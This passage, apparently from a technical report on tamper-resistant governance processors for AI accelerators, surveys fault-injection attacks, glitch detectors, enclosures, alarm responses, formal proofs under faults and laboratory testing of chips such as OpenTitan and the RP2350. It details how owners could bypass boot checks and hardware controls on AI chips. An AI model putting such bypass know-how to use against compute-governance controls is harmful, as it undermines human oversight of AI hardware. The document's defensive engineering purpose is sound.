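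Important yes-or-no signals also need codes, because if a single wire means "debugging allowed", an attacker can enable debugging by flipping one bit. OpenTitan uses four wires, with 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so an attacker should have to change all four. Nasahl and colleagues found that the design software had weakened this protection. Because the outer two bits were always equal, as were the inner two, the software built two registers instead of four, so two faults were enough. Setting the software to leave these registers unchanged restored the protection, which the team confirmed on the resulting gates.

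The team also examined a doubled counter, a circuit that could hold a usage count. It keeps two copies of the count and compares them, but the copies share one signal to count up and another to clear. A fault in either signal changes both copies in the same way, so the comparison does not detect it. OpenTitan documents this limit. A governance processor that counts work should give each copy its own signals.

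### Glitch detectors

A glitch detector raises an alarm when conditions on the chip are likely to cause faults, whether or not a fault has occurred. Traditional detectors each measure one quantity, such as voltage, clock speed or temperature. Intel uses a circuit that detects late signals directly.

Intel's tunable replica circuit sends a signal down a chain of gates and checks whether it arrives before the next clock tick. The chain imitates a slow path in the processor. The designer makes it slightly slower than any real path so that it fails first. In the earlier example, the clock period was 1 ns and the slowest path took 0.85 ns, so the processor fails when a disturbance slows it by more than about 18%. If ordinary noise slows it by up to 5%, and every path slows by the same proportion, the choice of replica delay has these effects:

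| Replica delay | Alarm when slowed by more than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 ns | 3% | Ordinary noise causes false alarms |
| 0.92 ns | 9% | The alarm comes before any fault, and noise doesn't trigger it |
| 0.84 ns | 19% | A slowdown between 18% and 19% causes faults without an alarm |

Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022) explain in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* why Intel chose this circuit. Intel already used it to monitor ageing, and a single small digital circuit can detect voltage, clock, electromagnetic and thermal attacks. It is also easy to move to a new manufacturing process. Traditional analogue sensors are more precise and can detect an attacker who raises the voltage and clock speed together. The replica circuit misses this attack, presumably because the higher voltage speeds up its signal enough to meet the shorter deadline.

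Intel first shipped the circuit in its 12th-generation Core processors, according to its announcement. Black Hat's *Fault-Injection Detection Circuits* (2022) calls it the company's first active detection of fault attacks in high-volume products. The circuit protects the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small separate processor in the chipset that is the computer's root of trust. This processor is close to a governance processor in size and purpose.

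Because transistors vary, Intel calibrates the detector on every chip. Factory equipment measures the replica's delay at normal voltage, calculates the alarm threshold and stores it in fuses. The first calibration missed some glitches. After engineers raised the threshold voltage, a new batch of chips detected glitches of every length tested, with no false alarms. Intel then hired Riscure, a security laboratory, which tried voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks and reported that the chip had detected every successful glitch.

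This is good evidence that a well-calibrated detector can work, though it comes from Intel's own presentation, which doesn't give the number of attempts Riscure made. Lasers were outside the scope. When Intel's detector raises an alarm, it resets the security processor and leaves the rest of the system running. To be suitable for governance on an AI chip, it would have to stop the accelerator too.

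Placement limits what any detector can find. Intel's detector monitors the power and clock entering the security processor, which suits disturbances that arrive by those routes. A laser spot or a small coil may disturb one register without affecting a detector elsewhere on the chip, so a designer needs several detectors close to the circuits that make decisions. They must also be active before the boot ROM starts. IOActive (2025) found the RP2350's detectors highly effective only at their highest sensitivity, and another researcher attacked a supply line that those detectors didn't monitor.

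False alarms matter more in a data centre than in a laptop. If each accelerator has one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 16,000 has 1,600 a year, or more than four a day. Meta's Llama 3 run had about nine interruptions a day from all causes, so these false alarms would increase interruptions by about half. At one false alarm per chip per century, the cluster would have one every two or three days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a manufacturer would need about 300 chip-years of testing without an alarm, for example 1,200 chips for three months. The test chips should run real AI workloads, because an accelerator's sudden changes in power use resemble voltage glitches.

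### Power and clock on the chip

Nemiroff and Tokunaga identify the clock and voltage pins as the main targets for attackers who don't open the package. An on-chip regulator converts a higher external voltage into the processor's supply, so a dip at the pins has to pass through the regulator first. But many regulators need capacitors or coils on the circuit board, which exposes the processor's supply outside the package again. The RP2350 has an on-chip regulator, yet IOActive could still reach the supply it produces. The protection is much better if the regulator and its capacitors are entirely inside the package.

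An on-chip oscillator removes the external clock pin as a target. If it is built from the same kind of gates as the processor, it can also compensate for some voltage dips. Suppose a dip increases both the processor's gate delays and the clock period by 25%. The slowest path then takes 1.06 ns instead of 0.85 ns, but the clock period grows from 1 ns to 1.25 ns, so the signal still arrives in time. A very short dip, or one that affects only part of the chip, might not slow both equally.

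Such an oscillator is too inaccurate to measure a licence period, so a governance processor needs a second clock for the date. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements. If the second clock uses a crystal outside the enclosure, the owner can slow it down. The processor can limit the damage by comparing the two clocks and requesting a signed timestamp from an external source before it renews a licence.

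Hardware can also make attacks harder to time. Ibex can insert dummy instructions at random intervals, which serve the same purpose as random delays in firmware. Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) note that fault countermeasures generally address single faults, because engineers consider multiple faults difficult or even impractical. Ledger's two-fault laser attacks contradict that assumption.

### Enclosures

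An enclosure can keep coils and lasers away from the chip and protect the wiring that most voltage attacks need. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and responds immediately. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident designs to be faster to build because they probably need neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. They suggest borrowing seals and continuous video monitoring from nuclear inspections.

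A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps the circuit and sensors working when the owner disconnects the power.

Another approach uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a secret key from tiny physical differences that nobody can copy. If the key comes from the electrical properties of the mesh, damaging the mesh destroys the key, even without a battery. This suits attestation, because a chip that has lost its key can no longer sign reports. It is weaker for enforcement, because the accelerator must be unable to run without something encrypted with the key, such as its firmware, and a single employee who leaked the unencrypted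 firmware could unlock every device. Reading the key can also take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds.

The heat from AI accelerators makes enclosures harder to build. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the secure boundary runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it also surrounds the plate, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne propose blocking any straight path through air openings with metal-coated foam and monitoring the foam by radio. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the boundary could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

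Repairs impose another limit, because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure has a 95% chance of lasting the year without a failure if it holds one accelerator, 66% if it holds eight, and under 3% if it holds a rack of 72. Spare accelerators inside could replace the failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which connect their chips through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where a single failure makes it harder to route data. Large enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow standard rack dimensions, but breaking into one gives the owner access to many accelerators.

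The best commercial precedents are much smaller devices. FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, demands the strongest physical protection at level 4, its highest level. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

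None of this amounts to a tested enclosure for a governance processor. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measured an accelerator's power use, but they listed a tamper-evident enclosure as future work. They also cited a prototype that detects intrusion by radio, which its developers had tested only with metal probes. Someone designing a governance processor now should treat the enclosure as a research project with an uncertain completion date, and make the processor as resistant to attack as possible without it.

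### What to do when an alarm sounds

All these defences ultimately raise an alarm, and the response determines how useful that alarm is. The choice of response depends on how likely a false alarm is and on what the owner could still do afterwards.

| Response | When it fits | Effect of a false alarm | What it leaves the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | One bad word from memory or a bus | A brief delay | Another attempt almost at once |
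| Reset | A lockstep mismatch or a detected glitch | An interrupted job | Another attempt after each start-up |
| Erase keys | Repeated alarms | The device is out of service until someone issues new keys | A working accelerator, if it can run without the keys |
| Disable the chip | A breached enclosure | A ruined accelerator | Nothing useful, if the response finishes in time |

Software shouldn't control the whole response to an alarm, because the processor that raised it may no longer be running the right program. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* describes a separate circuit that counts alarms and first interrupts the processor. If the processor doesn't respond in time, the hardware takes over. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module*, the later stages in the first chips are to wipe secrets, put the chip into a state called virtual scrap, and reset it.

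The owner may attack the alarm wires. OpenTitan sends each alarm over a pair of wires that should always carry opposite values, so forcing both to the same value triggers an alarm. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the alarm circuit also regularly tests each sender and expects a reply, so it detects any sender that an attacker has silenced.

Erasing keys takes time and power. An owner could cut the power before the erasure finishes or glitch the command that starts it. The device should therefore store enough energy to finish the erasure, and should confirm that the keys are gone. Similarly, Nasahl and colleagues explain that when an OpenTitan chip goes back to its manufacturer for debugging, it first erases its flash memory and checks three times that the erasure took place.

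A sensible rule for a governance processor would be to stop the accelerator and reset after any lockstep mismatch or detected glitch, recording the event in permanent memory before restarting so that the reset doesn't erase the record of earlier attempts. After several alarms, the processor should erase its attestation key and the keys that its interlock needs to exchange data with other devices, which limits how many attempts the owner gets from each chip. An inspector could then examine the device and install new keys, so an honest owner would lose time but not the hardware.

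Permanent destruction makes sense only against an overt owner and after the enclosure has been breached. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, antifuses (one-time switches that close permanently) throughout its circuits, and an experimental material that burns the chip's surface. Capacitors could be added to existing designs, while antifuses require changes to the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne want several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that the owner can't disable the system by defeating one. But each added sensor can also raise false alarms. If each of 16,000 accelerators averaged one false trigger every thousand years, the cluster would lose 16 a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce these losses, but the owner could then open the enclosure by defeating all but one sensor.

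## Proving security when faults can occur

An ordinary proof covers only runs in which every step follows the ISA, so it doesn't cover glitches. A proof of k-fault security also covers runs with up to k faults from a stated fault model. This stronger property is harder to prove, and some programs that are correct without faults don't have it, such as the original four-line signature check.

Researchers have proved security under faults for machine code, where a fault is a skipped instruction, and for a processor's gates, where a fault is a wrong bit. The machine-code proofs require no change to the processor, but each routine needs its own proof. A proof about the gates can cover every program the processor runs, but only if the hardware has enough redundancy to catch the faults.

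### Letting instructions fail

LAPSE, a framework Averill and colleagues presented in 2026, works on the finished binary, so no compiler can remove the protection afterwards. It extends Picinæ, an existing framework for proofs about machine code, and runs inside Rocq, a proof assistant in which people construct proofs step by step and a small core program checks every step.

LAPSE first lifts the binary, which means translating each machine instruction into simple statements about how it changes the registers, the memory and the address of the next instruction. In an ordinary proof, the description of each instruction is fixed. *SafeJIT* (2026), a proof about a compiler that generates machine code while a program runs, uses 87 lemmas to cover every form of instruction in its code. A typical lemma states that the processor fetches the instruction, updates the registers and moves on to the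 next address. If a fault makes the processor skip the instruction, it moves on without updating the registers, which the lemma rules out.

LAPSE allows for this by wrapping each lifted instruction in a choice. In simplified form, an instruction c becomes:

```
if faults_left > 0 and unknown = 1
    faults_left = faults_left − 1
else
    c
```

`unknown` is a bit the prover can't assume anything about, so the Rocq proof must cover both 0 and 1. The user sets k, the starting value of `faults_left`. Another counter records how many instructions have run since the last fault, so the user can also require a minimum distance between faults. Both counters exist only in the proof, and the program can't read or change them.

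In the original signature check, the proof splits into two cases at the branch on line 2. If the branch executes, the processor jumps to the stop and the proof succeeds. If the owner skips the branch, the prover has to show that the processor is allowed to run an image while `ok` is 0, which is impossible. The proof therefore fails at the instruction the owner would attack. If the program has two copies of the branch, skipping one reduces `faults_left` to 0, so the other must execute and the proof succeeds in both cases.

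A program with a loop can run for any number of steps, so no proof can follow each run from beginning to end. Instead, the user supplies invariants, statements that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point, such as the start of a loop. Rocq then only has to check, for each stretch of code between two such points, that if the invariant at the start holds, so does the one at the end. In a small example, Averill and colleagues count four stretches when no faults can occur and twelve when the processor may skip a step, because skipped branches create new routes through the program.

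### The routines proved with LAPSE

Averill and colleagues applied LAPSE to three programs compiled for 32-bit RISC-V. One was a password checker, and the other two were routines from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, and BearSSL, a smaller one.

OpenSSL's `CRYPTO_memcmp` compares two blocks of memory and should return 0 only if every byte matches. A boot ROM needs a function like this to compare hashes. The compiled routine has 14 instructions, and skipping one can defeat it. If the chip's owner uses a fault to skip the branch at the end of the loop during the first pass, the routine compares only the first byte and returns. The owner would then need only an image whose hash starts with the right byte, as about one in 256 does.

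LAPSE doesn't add protection itself, so the researchers first hardened the routine by hand, making each instruction idempotent and duplicating it, much as Moro, Heydemann and colleagues had done for Arm. This lengthened the routine to 38 instructions. The main invariant is that after i passes through the loop, the result register contains 0 exactly when the first i bytes match. An expert took about an hour to prove the hardened routine correct without faults, and another 15 minutes to extend the proof to any single skipped instruction. With better automation, the same argument also covered two skips, as long as the skipped instructions were not consecutive.

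BearSSL's `br_ccopy` copies a block of memory if a control value is 1 and leaves memory unchanged if it is 0. The researchers hardened it in the same way and proved that it remains correct when at most one instruction is skipped.

The password checker calls the comparison routine three times and accepts the password if at least two calls report a match. Skipping an instruction inside one call can corrupt only that call's result, and the other two still form a majority. But if the owner skips the instruction that returns from the routine, the processor continues into whatever code comes next, so the researchers duplicated the return instructions. They couldn't duplicate the calls, because RISC-V uses the same register for a function's first argument and its result, so a second call would treat the first call's result as a memory address.

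| Routine | Faults covered | Main proof without faults | Main proof with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CRYPTO_memcmp` | One skip, or two that are not consecutive | 60 lines | 60 lines |
| `br_ccopy` | One skip | 80 lines | 90 lines |
| Password checker | One skip | 260 lines | 400 lines |

The first two proofs were easy to extend because every instruction had a duplicate, so the argument for a fault-free run also worked after a skip. In the password checker, the comparison routine could return a wrong answer, and the proof had to track whether a fault had already happened and in which call. This proof took someone with intermediate experience 12 hours. Firmware that mixes several defences, like the eight-line signature check, would probably resemble the password checker more than the other two routines.

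Proofs in Picinæ usually establish that a routine's result is correct if it finishes, without establishing that it finishes. A fault that traps the boot ROM in an endless loop is therefore compatible with the theorem, and it is harmless only if the accelerator can't run during the loop.

### How the work grows with the number of faults

Each step at which a fault may occur gives Rocq another case to check. Averill and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, allowing k faults multiplies the work by

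> nᵏ

where n is the number of instructions that the proof steps through. For 1,000 instructions and two faults, the factor is 1,000² = 1,000,000. This is about twice the real number of pairs, because nᵏ counts each pair in both orders. If one case takes a hundredth of a second, a million take just under three hours. With three faults there could be a billion cases, which would take nearly four months.

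An invariant at the start of a loop keeps n small because the proof then covers only one pass through the loop. The hardened comparison routine has 38 instructions, so the factor for two faults is at most about 38² = 1,444, regardless of the length of the blocks it compares.

The extra cases take more computing time but not necessarily more human effort. LAPSE tries the argument from the fault-free proof on each new case, and that argument usually works in a program made of duplicated instructions. LAPSE can also finish each faulted path before starting the next, which reduced the memory needed for one proof from 4.4 to 3.6 gigabytes.

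Wider fault models are harder to handle. If a fault can put any value in any register, each step could add several hundred cases, many with a corrupted return address. Averill and colleagues consider this fault model unsuitable for their method. They think LAPSE could handle corrupted loads and stores, limited memory corruption, and single faults that skip several instructions, but they have not implemented these.

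### Following a fault through the gates

A machine-code proof assumes a list of possible faults. To find out which faults a disturbed circuit can cause, researchers have to include the circuit itself in the proof. Such proofs usually start from the netlist, the list of gates and connections that design software generates from the engineers' description of the chip.

Engineers can already prove that a processor design follows its ISA when no faults occur. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) does this for a variant of Ibex, the core on which OpenTitan's processor is based, by proving that the design and the official formal specification produce the same outputs to memory. The proof has no limit on the number of clock cycles, because a limit would make its coverage incomplete.

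A fault can leave a wrong bit in a register for thousands of cycles before the program uses it, so nobody knows in advance how many cycles a proof must cover. Earlier methods chose a fixed number of cycles and made two copies of the circuit for each one, one with the fault and one without. They miss any fault whose effects appear only after the last cycle. The secure version of Ibex is about as large as 130,000 simple gates, so covering even 100 cycles means reasoning about 26 million gates.

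These bounded methods still produced useful results on short programs. *Exploration of fault effects on formal RISC-V microarchitecture models* combined four versions of a PIN check with a RISC-V core and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. It also confirmed that a hardened version of the core resisted the attacks. *µARCHIFI* (Tollec, Asavoae and colleagues, 2023) turned this approach into an open-source tool. The tool could check a 46-instruction program on the secure Ibex in five minutes, but only for faults in about 2,500 places in the shadow core's registers.

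The methods could handle about 100 instructions and one fault. A preprint by Tollec and colleagues gives an analysis time of 25 hours for a program of that length, even with faults restricted to part of the circuit. A signature check in a boot ROM can easily run for thousands of instructions.

### Dividing the circuit into groups

*Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) avoids the limit by proving a property of a single clock cycle that carries over to the next. The method, called k-fault-resistant partitioning, applies to processors with redundant hardware, such as lockstep cores or error-detecting codes, that raises an alarm when it detects a mismatch.

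The method divides the processor's registers, including those that programs can't see, into groups. It then compares two copies of the processor that receive the same inputs, one with faults and one without. A group is damaged if its contents differ between the copies. As long as the total number of faults is at most k and no alarm follows, every clock cycle must satisfy two conditions:

> damaged groups at the next tick ≤ damaged groups now + new faults in this cycle
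>
> outputs of the faulty copy = outputs of the fault-free copy

For k = 1, the proof has two cases. If the copies agree and a fault occurs, the outputs must still be correct and at most one group may be damaged at the next tick. If one group is already damaged and no new fault occurs, the outputs must still be correct and the damage must not spread to a second group. In either case, raising an alarm instead also satisfies the requirement.

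Together these cases cover a run of any length. The cycle with the fault damages at most one group, and each later cycle starts and ends with at most one damaged group. The same argument covers a wrong bit that stays undetected for a million cycles. The solver only has to look a few cycles ahead, to allow for the delay before an alarm.

The division needs at least k + 1 groups, since k faults could otherwise damage all of them and leave none intact to reveal the error. In a lockstep processor, the obvious grouping is the main core in one group and the shadow core in another. A fault can spread within the main core, but the comparison with the shadow core raises an alarm as soon as the fault affects an output.

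The tool finds the groups automatically. It starts with every one-bit register in its own group and uses a solver to look for a fault that spreads too far without triggering an alarm. When the solver finds one, the tool merges the groups involved and searches again. Once the groups are stable, the tool looks for faults that silently corrupt an output, lists them, and repeats the search without them until it finds no more. This proves that the hardware catches or confines every fault not on the list.

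The method can also reject a secure circuit, because the solver may start the two copies in a state that the real processor never reaches. An engineer therefore has to examine each reported weakness before treating it as an attack.

### What the proof found in OpenTitan's processor

Tollec and colleagues analysed a development version of the secure Ibex core. Their fault model allows one brief bit flip anywhere in the circuit, including in the gates between registers. At first the tool merged every register of the lockstep system into a single group because of a one-bit register that switches the comparison off for a few cycles after a reset, while the shadow core catches up. If this register started with the wrong value, lockstep never worked. The researchers completed the proof by assuming that it started correctly, and OpenTitan adopted a change to protect the register.

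The register file, the set of registers that programs use, had a more serious weakness. Both cores shared one register file, and an error-detecting code protected each value in it. But a fault in the gates that select which register to read could deliver an intact value from the wrong register. The code could not detect this error because the value itself had not changed. Lockstep could not detect it either, because the main core read the register once and the shadow core received a copy of that value.

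| Part of the processor | Places where a fault could occur | Computing time | Result for one bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register file | 8,331 | 1.5 minutes | 172 places where a fault can go undetected |
| Repaired register file | 8,667 | 1.5 minutes | No undetected errors |
| Lockstep cores and comparator | 116,561 | 25 hours | No undetected errors |
| Whole core, without instruction cache | 125,080 | 42 hours | No undetected errors apart from the same 172 places |

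To repair the register file, the researchers replaced the register number with 32 wires, of which exactly one should be on. A checker raises an alarm if any other number of wires are on. The gates select each bit of the value separately, so a single fault can introduce at most one wrong bit, which the error-detecting code catches. OpenTitan also adopted this repair, which made the register file slightly smaller.

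The researchers left the core's sleep circuit out of the proof, because it stops the clock and their model assumes that all registers share a running clock. The proof also allows the alarm to come as late as two cycles after a wrong output.

### Combining the hardware proof with software

The hardware proof greatly shortens the list of faults that software has to withstand. Tollec and colleagues simulated the complete OpenTitan chip running various programs and injected only faults that the original register file could miss. They didn't have to repeat the hardware proof for each program.

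The most relevant program was the boot ROM's signature check, which executes 2,526 instructions. The researchers assumed a separate circuit had already done the signature arithmetic, then simulated 122,048 faults to try to make the boot ROM start a malicious image, and none succeeded. The test took about two and a half hours. The checks in OpenTitan's software caught faults that the hardware had missed.

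The researchers conclude that the signature check is robust against single bit flips. However, 26,810 of the simulations, or 22%, hit the time limit before the program either started the image or finished. Those runs may have crashed or become stuck, but some might have started the image if given more time. The simulation also didn't cover every possible input. So although the hardware result is a proof, the software result is only a large test.

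Other programs did worse. In all eight versions of VerifyPIN, some faults restored the attacker's remaining attempts. In six versions, including the most protected one, at least one fault let the attacker in without the right PIN. In some cases the program compared the correct PIN with itself, as on the SiFive chip. Faults in an unprotected encryption program often produced the kind of error from which known attacks can recover the key. For one such attack, 4,084 of 38,912 faults had the required effect.

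After the repair, the simulations are unnecessary for single bit flips, because the hardware no longer misses any. The main advantage of working at the level of gates is that a proof about the circuit stays valid when the firmware changes, which may happen every few months on a governance processor.

### Two and three faults

OpenTitan's designers intended their lockstep design to withstand one fault, and the method confirms that it doesn't withstand two. With two faults allowed (k = 2), the tool merged the main and shadow cores into one group in less than a minute, which leaves nothing to compare.

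Proofs for more faults are possible on smaller circuits. Tollec and colleagues proved that an AES encryption circuit withstands two faults. The proof took less than four hours on a laptop, while an earlier bounded tool had needed 130 hours on a server. They also examined a version designed to withstand three faults, and found an undetected attack that hit the main calculation, the redundant calculation and the checker. That version withstands three faults if attackers can't inject faults at 22 places in the checker, and proving this took 55 hours.

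*Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the presence of Soft Errors*, a thesis on bits flipped by radiation, reports that model checking a processor is rarely feasible with two simultaneous flips because of the running time and the number of states. It proposes a search strategy that reduces the work considerably. A designer who needs k = 2 may do better to add redundancy that simplifies the proof, such as a third core whose outputs must also agree, than to wait for a faster solver.

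### What the proofs still assume

Both kinds of proof depend on their fault model. LAPSE assumes that a skip removes exactly one whole instruction and that the processor otherwise follows the ISA. On a CHERI processor, each pointer carries limits on the memory it may reach, and the hardware checks them before every access. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes how a glitch may skip only this check and let the access go ahead. In LAPSE's model, the instruction either runs with its check or doesn't run at all, so a proof in this model would not cover this attack.

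The hardened OpenSSL routine has a similar gap. It loads each byte twice into the same register and uses the result of the second load, so it does not detect a pulse that corrupts that load. A single glitch that hits both copies of an instruction would also defeat it, as Yuce and colleagues demonstrated on another program with duplicated instructions.

The partitioning method models a fault as one wrong bit at one gate. This describes a precise laser better than a voltage dip, which can delay many signals in both cores at once. The proof also covers some larger disturbances, because an already damaged group may contain any wrong values. A pulse that scrambles hundreds of the main core's registers therefore counts as damage to one group if it leaves everything else intact. The proof does not cover a pulse that also changes the shadow core, although the delay between the cores may still expose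 the error.

The limit of k faults is an assumption about what the owner can do, and a proof cannot verify it. In 2014, *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* described two faults as practical if enough time passes between them. LAPSE's result for two skips covers many such attacks on the comparison routine. LAPSE's other results and the proof about Ibex assume at most one fault per run.

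The netlist also has to match the silicon. Tollec and colleagues generated theirs with Yosys, an open-source tool. A manufacturer using different software would get a different arrangement of gates, and design software sometimes removes redundant logic as unnecessary. Nasahl and colleagues checked OpenTitan's lockstep comparator for this and found that the redundant logic had survived. The proof should therefore use the final netlist and be repeated after any late change. Even then, it can't reveal a manufacturing defect or a modification made at the factory.

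The netlist model gives every wire the value 0 or 1 in each clock cycle, but the physical circuit is analogue. During a glitch, a register can become metastable, and one gate may then read it as 0 while another reads it as 1. A clock pulse may also reach some registers in time and others too late. A single bit flip can't represent either effect, though several flips at once sometimes can.

The proofs differ in how much one has to trust the tools. Rocq's small core checks every step of a LAPSE proof, so a mistake in the automation can't produce a false theorem. The partitioning result depends on a solver and about 4,000 lines of the researchers' own code. They have published the code, so others can repeat the analysis.

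### Whether the original guarantee returns

One can argue that proofs under faults restore the guarantees that glitching breaks. The repaired Ibex processor is the best evidence for this. After any single bit flip that the proof covers, it either produces the same outputs as a fault-free processor or raises an alarm. If another proof shows that the fault-free design follows the ISA, an ordinary proof about the firmware holds again until the alarm, and firmware developers would not have to consider faults.

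Nobody seems to have combined these proofs for a single chip. The proof that a core follows its ISA covers CHERIoT-Ibex, and the partitioning proof a development version of the secure Ibex. Averill and colleagues also claim less than a full restoration, concluding that formal verification "need not assume idealized hardware to remain tractable".

Critics can reply that the assumption has only moved from the ISA to the fault model. Pebay Peyroula (2018) warns that people often design software fault models without considering the hardware, and that defences based on them don't guarantee good protection. This matters more when an attacker causes the faults than when cosmic rays do, because random faults outside the model may be rare enough to ignore, but an owner who has read the proof will look for them.

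A proof that allows for one fault still assumes that the attacker can't cause two well-placed faults, or one outside the fault model. This can be a much better assumption than the original one, that the processor follows its ISA, which is false when the owner of an ordinary processor can make it violate its ISA with cheap equipment. Whether the owner can break the new assumption depends on the chip and takes more skill to find out. Engineers can also test the new assumption. Belloli (2021), in *Netlist Level Based Fault Injection Simulation*, notes that results from simulated faults are only as good as the fault model, and that experiments on manufactured chips are the most accurate.

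For the secure Ibex, the assumption of one flipped bit is probably too narrow for voltage and electromagnetic attacks. The failed proofs were still useful because they exposed weaknesses in the design. An owner with better equipment than the model assumed could still have exploited the register file, and 42 hours of computing is a short time to spend finding such a flaw before manufacture. Designers should therefore attempt these proofs even if the final theorem covers only some of the attacks they expect.

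## Testing the finished chip

Laboratories disturb real chips thousands or millions of times and record the results, because a proof about a netlist can't establish what a voltage dip does to the manufactured chip. Outside researchers have also published attacks on two chips with unusually strong protection, Raspberry Pi's RP2350 and the main processor of Microsoft's original Xbox One.

### How a laboratory tests a chip

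Testers usually start with a simple program of their own, so they know exactly what the chip should do. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* describes such a test on the RP2350, a microcontroller with four glitch detectors that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. The testers ran a program that counts in a loop, briefly disturbed the supply voltage, checked the final count, and reset the chip. They tried a wide range of disturbances, narrowed these to the promising ones, and tested each of the detectors' four sensitivity settings.

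They sorted the attempts by outcome. The last column gives the significance of each outcome for a governance processor.

| Outcome | What the testers saw | On a governance processor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The right count | The disturbance was too weak or badly timed |
| Reset | A crash or restart | Harmless only if the accelerator stops too |
| Detected | A wrong count, with one to four detectors triggered | The attack fails if the response to the alarm is fast enough |
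| Success | A wrong count and no alarm | The owner may be able to use this fault |
| Unknown or error | Garbled or unexpected output | Needs investigation |

Unexpected output deserves attention because Ledger's attack on the MediaTek phone chip began when a fault made the chip send out its memory.

At the two lowest settings, the RP2350's detectors never triggered, and up to 14% of glitches changed the count. At the third setting, nearly 7% still changed it without triggering an alarm. At the highest setting, the rate of undetected changes fell to about one in 625,000. The equipment made about 30 attempts per second, so an undetected change still took less than six hours on average.

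IOActive notes that its test conditions were ideal. The testers had a precise signal to time the glitch, the chip restarted quickly, and the program repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles. A boot ROM may execute the decisive branch only once per start-up. If the chip could restart only once every three seconds, like the AMD server board, 625,000 attempts would take about 22 days, and each attempt would probably be less likely to work. IOActive estimates that a real attack by this method might take several months.

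One search at the highest setting found no successful glitch, which IOActive attributes to too few attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about

> 3/n

To show that fewer than one in 625,000 attempts succeed, testers need nearly 1.9 million failed attempts in a row. These take 17 hours at 30 attempts per second, but 65 days at one every three seconds. A report of "no successful attacks" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it includes the number of attempts. Even after 1.9 million failures, the result applies only to the kinds of disturbance that the testers tried.

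### Rating an attack under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate security products. For smart cards and similar chips, European evaluators give each successful attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to samples it needs, so harder attacks score higher. They score each attack twice, once for developing it and once for repeating it on another chip by following the original attacker's instructions.

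Even if an expert needs more than a month to develop a glitching attack on a chip with a public design, someone less skilled can then repeat it in under a day.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than ten chips: 0 | Fewer than ten chips: 0 |
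| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 9 |

The attack scores 22 points. A further factor applies when the attacker needs specially prepared samples. A chip can earn the top grade, resistance to an attacker with high attack potential, only if no known attack on it scores below 31, so a chip open to this attack would not qualify.

If both steps needed closely guarded design information, the attack would score another 11 points, for a total of 33, and the chip could keep its grade. So the same chip can pass or fail depending on how well its maker guards the design documents. This is reasonable for a payment card whose design is secret. A governance processor with a published design gets no points for secrecy, so its hardware and firmware have to make the attack harder in other ways to reach the same score.

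A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product and the claims in its security target, which the maker supplies. If the security target doesn't mention stopping an accelerator, the laboratory has no reason to test that. Buyers often look at the evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which mainly indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined the design and its development. AVA_VAN, a grade that goes up to 5, is more informative about glitching because it indicates how capable an attacker the product resisted.

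Even an AVA_VAN.5 certificate doesn't establish that a state would fail to break the chip. An attack gets the same five points for development time whether it took six weeks or three years to develop, and an attack that scores 35 doesn't count against the certificate, even though a state could easily afford it. The certificate also reflects only the attacks that evaluators knew at the time, and equipment gets cheaper.

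### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the standard for cryptographic modules. Laboratories check a module against a list of requirements for one of four levels. They don't score the difficulty of the attacks they find.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 1 or 2 is almost no evidence that a module resists glitching. Level 3 requires either a circuit that reacts when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range, or tests showing that the module stays secure in those conditions. A module can pass such tests and still be vulnerable to a voltage dip lasting a few billionths of a second. Only level 4 requires protection against deliberately induced faults.

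The certificate also covers only the cryptographic module. It can show that a governance processor stores its attestation key in an approved way, but not that the processor enforces its licence rules correctly or that the interlock closes when the processor crashes. A buyer would need to test both separately.

### Five attacks on the RP2350

Raspberry Pi tested the RP2350 more openly than chip makers usually do. Before the launch, it worked with two hardware security researchers, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*. In August 2024 it offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

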